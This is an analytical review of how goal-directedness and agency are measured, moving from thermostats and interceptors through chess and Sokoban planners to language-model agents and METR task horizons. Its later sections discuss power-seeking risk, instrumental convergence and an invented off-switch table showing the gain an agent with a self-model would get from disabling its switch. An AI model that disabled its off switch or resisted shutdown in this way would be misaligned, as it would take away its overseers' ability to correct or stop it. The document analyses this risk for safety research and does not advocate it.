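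The ceiling therefore grows with time. If the same thermostat makes a choice every five minutes for a year, its ceiling is about 73,000, over 500 times the chess player's. Dividing by the number of choices doesn't help much. The chess player then has the highest ceiling, at 3.4 per choice against 0.69 for the other two, but a thermostat with thirty heat settings would also get 3.4.

A player who looks ten moves ahead and a table that lists the same moves get the same MEG score, because MEG compares choices with predictions, regardless of how the system arrived at its choices. The score can also fail to show how far ahead a system is looking. Suppose someone's choice today affects their savings next year only through their bank balance tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues proved that, in a case like this, the person scores at least as high for pursuing tomorrow's balance as for pursuing next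 year's savings. They see this as an advantage, since an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a year. But the observer can't tell from tomorrow's score whether the person has a long-term goal or only wants money tomorrow, a difference that matters a great deal on the threshold view.

MEG also doesn't measure danger, since multiplying every gain and loss by a million leaves it unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues wanted this property because the units in which someone writes down a goal are arbitrary. One correct choice between left and right for a piece of cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one correct choice between firing and holding when an airliner is overhead, so the interceptor's low maximum score is not evidence that it is safe.

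### A yes-or-no test

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition doesn't measure how goal-directed a system is. It also requires that the system be able to find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials.

Their mouse stands on ice. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse's best choice is to set off to the right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If someone polishes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, then once the mouse has learned this, it should set off to the left, because it will usually slip right. A mouse that makes this switch is an agent, but a rock that happens to be the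 right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish a goal from a means to it, which MEG has trouble doing. If someone hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position was only a means of getting cheese.

A factory-wired thermostat fails this test, as the example of the heater altered to cool the room showed. MEG would not detect the failure. With the altered heater, the thermostat would make the worst possible choice every time in a cold room, but MEG counts the worst choices as much as the best ones, so the thermostat's ceiling would still be 139 for 200 choices. This is a good reason to prefer a test that changes the environment over one that relies only on observation.

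The thermostat passes the test only when considered together with its designers, and Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent because it adapts, but the finished policy is frozen and generally isn't an agent. A weapon with a frozen policy could therefore fail the test while still pursuing its target effectively. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Patriot fits this pattern, because its computer would have gone on applying the same criteria after the shootdowns of 2003, while the Army changed its procedures.

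The heating controller with its table of rewards would meet this threshold while it was learning, so the threshold is well below planning. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition to describe "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and leaves aside whether it has experiences.

A yes-or-no answer also depends on how someone sets up the problem, even though it looks firmer than a score. Kenton and colleagues' procedure starts from a diagram of causes. Some variables in the diagram stand for ordinary events, and others for the rules that connect them, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the procedure finds an agent if the diagram of the mouse includes the rules as variables, but not if it leaves them out, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. Kenton and colleagues themselves write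 that what counts as a decision is "frame-dependent".

### How an observer's assumptions change the verdict

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and colleagues calculate an observer's probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They describe an agent by a goal and a device by fixed reactions. The observer starts with even odds, watches the system and updates toward the kind of description that better predicted its behavior.

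The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classified it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method gave odds of more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it moved at random, neither description fitted well, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device.

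In the most informative trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An observer who allowed for agents that switch goals would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while one who assumed that agents stick to one goal would find that the same path fitted a device better.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method, like MEG, uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that it is of little use for a single choice between two options, since a rule for making that choice is about as short as any description of the system's goal.

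### The case against objective measurement

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its arguments change how to interpret the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Every way of moving then achieves the same result, so a mouse that wanders at random is as successful as one that searches. They say the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, which Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true but fairly harmless, because every behaviour also equally lacks goal-directedness towards it.

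The example shows that MEG can't distinguish a mouse that would run to cheese if there were any from a mouse that is indifferent to cheese. A torpedo in an empty sea raised the same difficulty for Rosenblueth and colleagues. The remedy is to put cheese in the grid and watch the mouse again. This is easy with a mouse, but people may not want to create the situation in which a dangerous system would show its goal.

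Next, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the mouse counts as collecting black holes depends on how someone models the situation. If the model includes only whether the mouse falls in, the score is 0. If it also includes how soon, a mouse that takes the shortest path could score well. Both results seem right to me as answers to different questions, and a modeller can avoid confusion by saying which question they asked.

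Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or be happy to have it tomorrow. They ask how anyone could tell a system that pursues a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from one that pursues the same goal with an extra condition, such as winning by a certain margin. Experiments such as swapping the cheddar for mozzarella or locking the cheese away until morning rule out some descriptions, but others will always fit every result so far.

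For defence, an engineer may not need to rule out every other goal that would fit the gun's behaviour. Mounting Phalanx on a barge would show whether it protects the ship or itself. Whether its goal covers missiles of a colour that no enemy uses matters much less. The serious risk is that the gun will meet a condition nobody thought to test, and a more precise formula for goal-directedness wouldn't remove that risk.

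In the last version, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If the second mouse sees the first walking away from the smell, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may also be reasoning about the second. The causal diagram now contains a loop, and methods for resolving it require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness becomes intractable to model when agents influence each other.

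They acknowledge that a quantity can be hard to calculate and still exist, like next month's weather. But the two mice expose a practical weakness that matters more for defence than for most uses of AI, because a defender always has an opponent who adapts. A score from a test range with a fixed set of attacks could be a poor guide to what the defender will do against an opponent who has studied it.

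Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not avoid these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, so there is no common trace of it to find.

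The experiment is too small to support much. The networks only sorted points into two groups, and by Butlin's standard a program that only labels examples isn't an agent. Failing to read a network's raw weights also doesn't rule out reading its activity while it runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with that kind of probing. MacDermott and colleagues think methods that examine a network's internals could eventually do better than MEG when conditions change, but that these methods were still at an early stage in 2024.

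Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores may be useful tools, provided that people state the assumptions behind them. They also suggest putting systems into realistic simulations with other agents to see how persistent behaviour develops. They object to treating a score as a property of the system alone, because in their view it reflects how well the system fits somebody's model of it.

### Four choices behind every verdict

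In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. They start from four common requirements: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these requires first making a choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

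Observing a system's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to want 20°C, and a rock can be said to want to convince everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour also fits the goal of someone to whom nothing matters, because none of their choices could be a mistake. So an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple or useful goals, to separate meaningful goals from silly ones.

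Adaptation is less obvious, but Phalanx provides an example. Suppose every shell passes two metres to the left of the missile, so the computer shifts the aim to the right. One observer could say that the gun adapted because its aim changed, which makes it look like the mouse on the polished ice. Another could say that during the same burst of fire it followed one unchanging rule, "shift the aim by the measured gap", which makes it look more like the thermostat.

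Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one possibility. Their word "arbitrary" goes too far if it means that every frame is as good as any other, since a frame in which rocks want to be recognised as rocks wouldn't help a geologist predict anything new.

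Some researchers hope to find the frame in the system itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a living thing's most basic goal is to remain alive, and that no observer assigned it. Their approach doesn't help with weapons or software, because they say a machine's goal usually comes from its designer. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of lifelike patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, raises the possibility of calculating goal-directedness from how a system moves and recovers after a disturbance. This would place a marble in a bowl and a simulated creature on one continuous scale, but the study doesn't settle whether it would work.

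*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal, also treats goal-directedness as a continuum, running from simple physical systems to organisms and AI. But it adds tests that intervene on a system to distinguish behaviour that only appears goal-directed from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. A thermostat stores a target but does nothing to protect it. Turning the dial from 20 to 15 changes what the device does in every later situation, and it then works just as steadily towards 15. A system that detected the change and turned the dial back would be stabilising its goal in a much more worrying sense. MEG could give the two systems the same score until someone turned the dial.

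### What a degree view loses

Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h inside a train moving at 150 km/h is moving at 155 km/h relative to the track. Speed limits still work because everyone measures speed relative to the road, and simple arithmetic converts one frame into another. People haven't agreed on a frame for agency and have no rule for converting between frames.

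Without them, the degree view has no single scale on which a designer could aim for "a moderate amount". A law that allowed defensive systems a MEG of up to 50 would permit the interceptor and could ban the thermostat. A manufacturer could also lower a product's maximum MEG, without changing the product, by recording one choice every ten seconds instead of one every second. Whether a bounded agent fell in the middle region would depend partly on who set the region's boundaries.

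Engineers could compare an interceptor's goal-directedness scores before and after a software update by running it through the same simulated attacks, with the same goals, options and time steps. If its score for protecting its own launcher rose sharply, they would have a good reason to investigate. They would need some caution, since MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different early choice leads them into different situations.

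The threshold view avoids only part of the problem. A formal line between agents and everything else depends on the choice of frame just as a score does, and people still have to decide what counts as a self-model. But some of the questions that the threshold view makes important have answers that don't depend on the length of a time step. For example, engineers can disconnect an interceptor's off switch, let its computer detect the change, and see whether it chooses targets differently.

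## Chess and Go programs that plan far ahead on a board

Unlike Phalanx and Patriot, a chess program chooses what to do by comparing where different moves would lead. The best of these programs look far ahead and beat any human, yet people don't worry that one will resist being switched off, so they are a good test of whether planning alone marks the threshold.

### How the search works

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position, proposes moves by giving each one a probability, and estimates the position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The tree search uses these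 estimates to explore possible continuations.

The search runs hundreds of simulations for each move. A simulation starts from the current position and favours moves that have a high average value so far, a high probability from the network and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds this value to the running average of every move that led there. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

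AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the result of each simulated move. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model to do this. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained that model to predict only what the search needs: good moves, the value of a position and any immediate reward. The model's internal states don't have to resemble a board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go.

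### A sacrifice in three moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which the best move looks bad at first. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The sequence takes three moves, counting each player's turn separately.

Suppose White could also make a quiet move that the network values at +0.3, while it values the position with the knight on g6 at −0.4 and the position after the pawn takes the knight at −0.6. (These values are invented.) Checkmate is worth +1. For simplicity, assume that each simulation of the knight move goes one step further than the last until it reaches checkmate, and that all later simulations repeat the winning line.

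| Simulations of the knight move | Latest position reached | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knight on g6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Pawn has taken the knight | −0.5 |
| 3 | Checkmate | 0 |
| 4 | Checkmate | +0.25 |
| 5 | Checkmate | +0.4 |
| 100 | Checkmate | +0.97 |

The knight move overtakes the quiet move at the fifth simulation. The search would have dropped the knight move after the first disappointing result if it did not favour moves with few visits.

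A controller that evaluated only the position right after its own move would wrongly choose the quiet move. Looking one move further would make the knight offer compare even worse, because the knight would then be lost. A homing torpedo is limited in the same way, since it can't turn away from a ship now to get a better approach later.

### What keeps the plans on the board

AlphaZero's plans concern only the game, for three reasons. The first is that its world model doesn't include the computer it runs on or the person who can switch that computer off. In chess, the network receives only the last eight positions, the player's colour, castling rights, and counts of moves and repetitions.

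The program's actions are also limited to chess moves, so it cannot buy a faster processor or lock a door. The network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, and the program removes any that are illegal in the current position.

Finally, the program's goal ends with the game, which is scored as a loss, a draw or a win. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, but DeepMind trained the model to predict that the value stays the same from then on, so its plans don't depend on anything after the game.

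A longer search doesn't remove any of these limits. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move in Go, and it kept getting stronger when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed it up to ten seconds. Even a century per move would only let it compare more Go moves. Being unplugged during a match might make it lose on time, but no branch of its search represents being unplugged.

Removing one limit may not be enough to make the program dangerous. Suppose its goal became winning as many games as possible this year. Staying switched on would help, but the search couldn't find this because its model contains only boards. If engineers added the off switch to the model, the search could predict that being switched off would mean fewer wins, but it would have no move to prevent that. If they also added an action that locks the switch, the same search that found the knight sacrifice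 could find that locking the switch leads to more wins, which would make staying switched on an instrumental goal.

Chess and Go programs show that planning in a closed world is not enough for dangerous agency. This counts against placing the threshold at planning alone, but not against the usual threshold view, which also requires a self-model. The programs suggest two more conditions, that a system's actions reach outside its task and that its goal extends beyond that task. Both can vary by degree. For example, a program's goal might cover the next game, the next tournament or every game it will ever play.

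AlphaZero is harmless more because it only plays board games than because of how it plans. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one trained for chess can't play Go well. But the algorithm was the same for all three games, and MuZero also used it to learn 57 Atari video games from screen images. With other inputs, actions and rewards, much the same search could be used for real-world tasks. AlphaZero's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence about a planner that has to defend something outside a game, especially if that includes its own hardware.

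### Why long goals need a world model

AlphaZero's designers gave it a world model in the form of the rules. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot become good at long tasks without learning such a model.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two available actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another stays fixed over time. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't choose at random. People can give it many different goals, each a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They call this a bounded agent,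 where "bounded" refers to the limit on its failure rate.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, but first it presses one of two buttons. The left button commits it to at most *k* openings and the right button to more than *k*. The right button is better when *k* is 2, with a 62% chance of success, but the left is better when *k* is 3, with a 65% chance. A competent agent therefore switches buttons between 2 and 3, which reveals that the door opens roughly 30% of the time. With a thousand pushes, the switch would come very close to 300, and the estimate would be much more precise.

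If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The same guarantee applies to an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 501 and a perfect agent at depth 51. The error bound of 0.71 guarantees nothing, because no guess at a probability can be more than 0.5 away from a true value of 0.5.

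The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimise only the next step. To get an immediate result, an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. It should choose the same button whether two buttons work 90% and 10% of the time or 11% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough model from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind. Such an agent therefore doesn't need a model, and its choices wouldn't reveal one, though it could still have one.

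The result looks most like a threshold followed by gradual improvement. Goals that concern only the next step guarantee nothing about an agent's model, but longer goals guarantee a model that improves steadily with the depth of the goals and the agent's competence. For a weak agent, this improvement is so slow at first that the threshold is hard to see. For example, at δ = 0.9, the formula gives no useful limit for a 50% event until the goals are more than 21 steps deep.

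Part of the slope's shape also comes from the method of proof. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a tighter limit for individual transitions, which is 0.04 instead of 0.22 for a perfect agent at depth 11. They also proved that as goals get deeper without limit, an imperfect agent that reacts only to the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of total failure. They therefore expect agents to model some parts of the world accurately and others poorly. Their procedure certifies one transition at a time, but the inspector must already know that transition's true probability.

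Some of the original assumptions were unnecessary. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that competence on average is enough. Richens and colleagues had already seen signs of this in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals of every depth they tested, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model. The model's average error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

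A break at the second step would be a poor threshold for dangerous agency, because many harmless tasks take several steps. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan or that it has a model of itself. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this sort can guarantee that an agent distinguishes things its goals never test. If all of a system's goals concern a board, its competence guarantees only a model of the board.

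### Look-ahead that nobody built in

Planning can also develop inside a network without a search program. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, using only the network that proposes moves. The network processes each position once, in 15 layers, and plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing ones that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because those were the most likely to need look-ahead.

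Leela's network stores separate information for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed a position slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both versions and copied the stored information for one square from the changed version into the original. If the network then gave the original's best move a lower probability, its choice had depended on the information stored for that square.

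In the knight puzzle, the square h4 was very important in the middle layers, although the rook doesn't go there until the third move. Across all the puzzles, interfering with the third move's destination in the tenth layer was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Interfering with the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, was equivalent to a cut to only 37%. A simple program trained to read the network's internal activity predicted the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar program on an untrained copy of the network.

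These results show look-ahead along a single line of play, in positions selected to need it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves and evidence that the network considers alternative lines, though the effects varied greatly with the type of position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the transformer reasons in parallel.

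Leela's network learned from moves that a search had chosen, so its training favoured anything that reproduced the results of searching. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban by reward alone, without giving it a world model or a search program. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

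Bush and colleagues found that the network's internal activity encoded, for each square, which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. Together these formed a route that the network extended from both ends and revised when the route hit an obstacle. To test whether the route guided the network's behaviour, they built 200 levels where the player could take a short path or a long one. The network normally took the short path. When they edited the player's planned route in the network's last layer, it took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% after random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's planned route worked 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% for random edits.

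Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a learned world model. When they erased the stored plans at each step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. After they multiplied the strength of the connections that extend a route by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. A planning horizon that developed in training may therefore be easy to lengthen afterwards, which is a weakness if a bounded agent's safety depends on a short one.

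A manufacturer might call a trained defence system reactive because it contains no search program and turns each sensor reading directly into an action. Leela's network also fits that description, so a trained system could fit it and still plan ahead. This problem doesn't arise with Phalanx, because its rules are written by hand.

Watching a trained system's behaviour may not reveal whether it looks ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the right answer but its later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Most of the right answers involved sacrifices, like the knight on g6. Judging by its final moves, the network seemed to have missed them, though its look-ahead was working normally. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved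 71.7% of these puzzles. A system could therefore appear reactive in tests and later start to act on its look-ahead after a modest change.

Examining the system's internal activity is a better test, but it also has limits. Bush and colleagues found plans partly because they had guessed that a Sokoban network would represent pushes square by square. Someone inspecting a trained interceptor would also have to guess what its plans might be about, and failing to find any would not prove that it had none.

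## Language-model agents that plan over long tasks and model themselves

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads an instruction, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again. AlphaZero's knowledge, actions and goal were all confined to a board game. A language-model agent has learned from text about computers, companies and the ways people switch AI systems off, and it can act through almost any software its operators connect, but it is less clear how broad its goals are.

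### Planning with strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the threshold argument around three properties. The first is advanced capabilities, which means that the AI outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model also covers the effects that gaining or keeping power over people and the outside world would have.

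Carlsmith sets few other conditions on planning. A system can have goals that are short-term or vary with circumstances, it doesn't have to keep learning after training, and it can consist of many parts that don't plan themselves. AlphaZero and MuZero qualify, while thermostats and forest fires don't. A language model that just writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, because it isn't choosing its words to make the business succeed.

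Carlsmith offers a rough test for strategic awareness. The system should be able to work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it should use the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the Go board. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. A chatbot in 2026 can answer both questions fluently, since people have written for decades about machines that resist their makers. Whether an agent uses that knowledge to choose its actions is still an open question, and asking it won't settle this.

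The off switch shows why the combination matters. Suppose an agent has a job to finish, and in each hour there is a 2% chance that someone switches it off for unrelated reasons. Suppose also that it could disable the switch beforehand, with certain success and at no cost. (These assumptions are invented and generous.)

| Length of the job | Chance of finishing if the switch works | Gain from disabling the switch |
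|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 2 points |
| 10 hours | 82% | 18 points |
| 40 hours | 45% | 55 points |
| 100 hours | 13% | 87 points |

An agent without a self-model predicts no gain from disabling the switch, however far ahead it plans, because its world model contains no event in which it stops working. An agent with a self-model that plans only an hour ahead predicts a gain of 2 points, which a small risk of getting caught would outweigh. An agent with a self-model that plans a week ahead has a strong reason to disable the switch, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. The predicted gain rises smoothly with the planning horizon, but only for agents that have a self-model.

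Carlsmith generalises this as "instrumental convergence". If a planning, strategically aware system does things its designers didn't intend because its objectives are faulty, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too, at least in some circumstances. Power is almost by definition useful for a wide range of objectives. Such a system may have reason to stay switched on, gain resources, protect its present objectives and become more capable. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

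His examples also distinguish this danger from what can go wrong with an interceptor. He compares an AI with the wrong objective to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target. A Patriot interceptor did roughly this when it steered into an American fighter. Such behaviour is competent and unintended, but it isn't power-seeking. He also imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. People could be badly hurt, but the operators could disconnect the AI without it resisting.

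One of Carlsmith's own examples makes the threshold less clear. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the others. The hiders learned to take ramps they had no direct use for and lock them in place so that the seekers couldn't climb in. They were controlling resources to serve another goal, yet Carlsmith isn't sure how much planning to ascribe to the players. As with the heating controller that locked its own cover, reward over many attempts can produce such a tactic without any foresight. The threshold argument is therefore about tactics that a system works out in a new situation, before it has been rewarded for them.

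### Why long tasks might require something like wanting

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that anyone who wants agents to do long jobs will end up building much of what Carlsmith says would make an agent dangerous. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it keeps steering back towards that outcome whatever gets in the way. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to talk about its goals.

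Long tasks involve obstacles that nobody could list beforehand, so an agent that finishes them must be good at noticing obstacles and getting round them. Soares thinks this is nearly a tautology. He adds that an agent's target may not be the one its trainers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they developed a taste for food, warmth and company, and later invented birth control. If people discover that a capable agent has the wrong target and try to shut it down, their attempt is another obstacle for it to get round.

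A language model can also help with a long project without wanting anything in this sense. A person might return each morning, describe the latest setback and ask what to do next. The model's answers could be excellent, but the person is the one who persists. Agent software weakens this objection because it prompts the model for the next step automatically, so the model and the software together do keep returning to the target. Still, the operators wrote that software and can make it stop prompting the model after an hour.

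Soares's last step is the weakest, because a system that persists through obstacles within a task won't necessarily resist the person who set it. Someone can return to a crossword many times in a day, trying one approach after another, and still stop when the fire alarm rings. A reviewer of Soares's essay makes a similar point and suggests three ways to avoid such resistance. A system could also want to act with integrity, and want this more than it wants to finish the task. Its training could produce a drive to finish tasks that doesn't extend to betraying people. Or developers could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer admits that each has practical difficulties.

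### Ngo's six scales

The AI researcher Richard Ngo also thinks goal-directed AI could be dangerous, but he breaks agency into six traits and treats each as a spectrum.

| Trait | What the system does | An example with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A superb model of physics that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only splits questions into smaller ones |
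| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their results | A person who keeps a promise whatever follows |
| Scale | Responds to effects that are distant or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards one plan | A person whose impulses defeat their long-term aims |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan as circumstances change | A program that makes one plan and follows it regardless |

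A satellite navigator is a little consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around traffic, but it has at most slight amounts of the other traits. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Ngo thinks these traits have to develop in training and don't come automatically with intelligence, so a system trained mainly to answer questions might become extremely knowledgeable without them.

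Ngo's view is closer to Carlsmith's and Soares's than the two labels suggest. Carlsmith writes that strategic awareness "comes in degrees", and Soares writes that wanting isn't all-or-nothing. Ngo links instrumental goals to danger only when an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from them and the agent pursues those final goals to extremes. All three could accept that the traits vary gradually and that the risk rises sharply when enough of them occur together.

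They dispute how easily a goal spreads beyond its ordinary setting. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives. Almost nobody does this, partly to save money but also because most people don't take "get a coffee" to mean "maximise the probability that I have a coffee". If an AI's goals work the same way, it might be able to calculate the 55-point gain from disabling its off switch but never consider doing so. Ngo still expects some goals to spread, because humans, who evolved in small groups, now try to change the whole world, and because companies will want AI that can pursue aims over years. His account allows for a bounded agent that plans extensively but has small-scale goals, provided that training can keep them small.

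### What task length measures

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and publishes *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time humans took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

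A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 40 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can also be unreliable on much shorter tasks. Suppose it has even odds on a 40-hour task, and its odds fall by 45% (an invented figure) each time the task doubles in length. It would then succeed 80% of the time on 8-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. For a defender that faces a thousand attacks, the 99% horizon would matter far more than the 50% one.

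METR counts a task as long only when its steps depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault reveals another.

This makes the time horizon an imperfect guide to the planning horizon. A programmer can spend a week fixing faults as they appear without comparing options more than an hour ahead. An agent could finish the same job by responding to error messages, much as a torpedo responds to errors in its heading. The world model that Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees also need not include the system itself.

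### Looking for a break in the curve

The horizons METR measures have grown very fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts that in January the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. She guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, though it had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

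In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's earlier 2026 update, had already noted the faster pace and predicted that it would slow once training by reward took up a large share of computing budgets.

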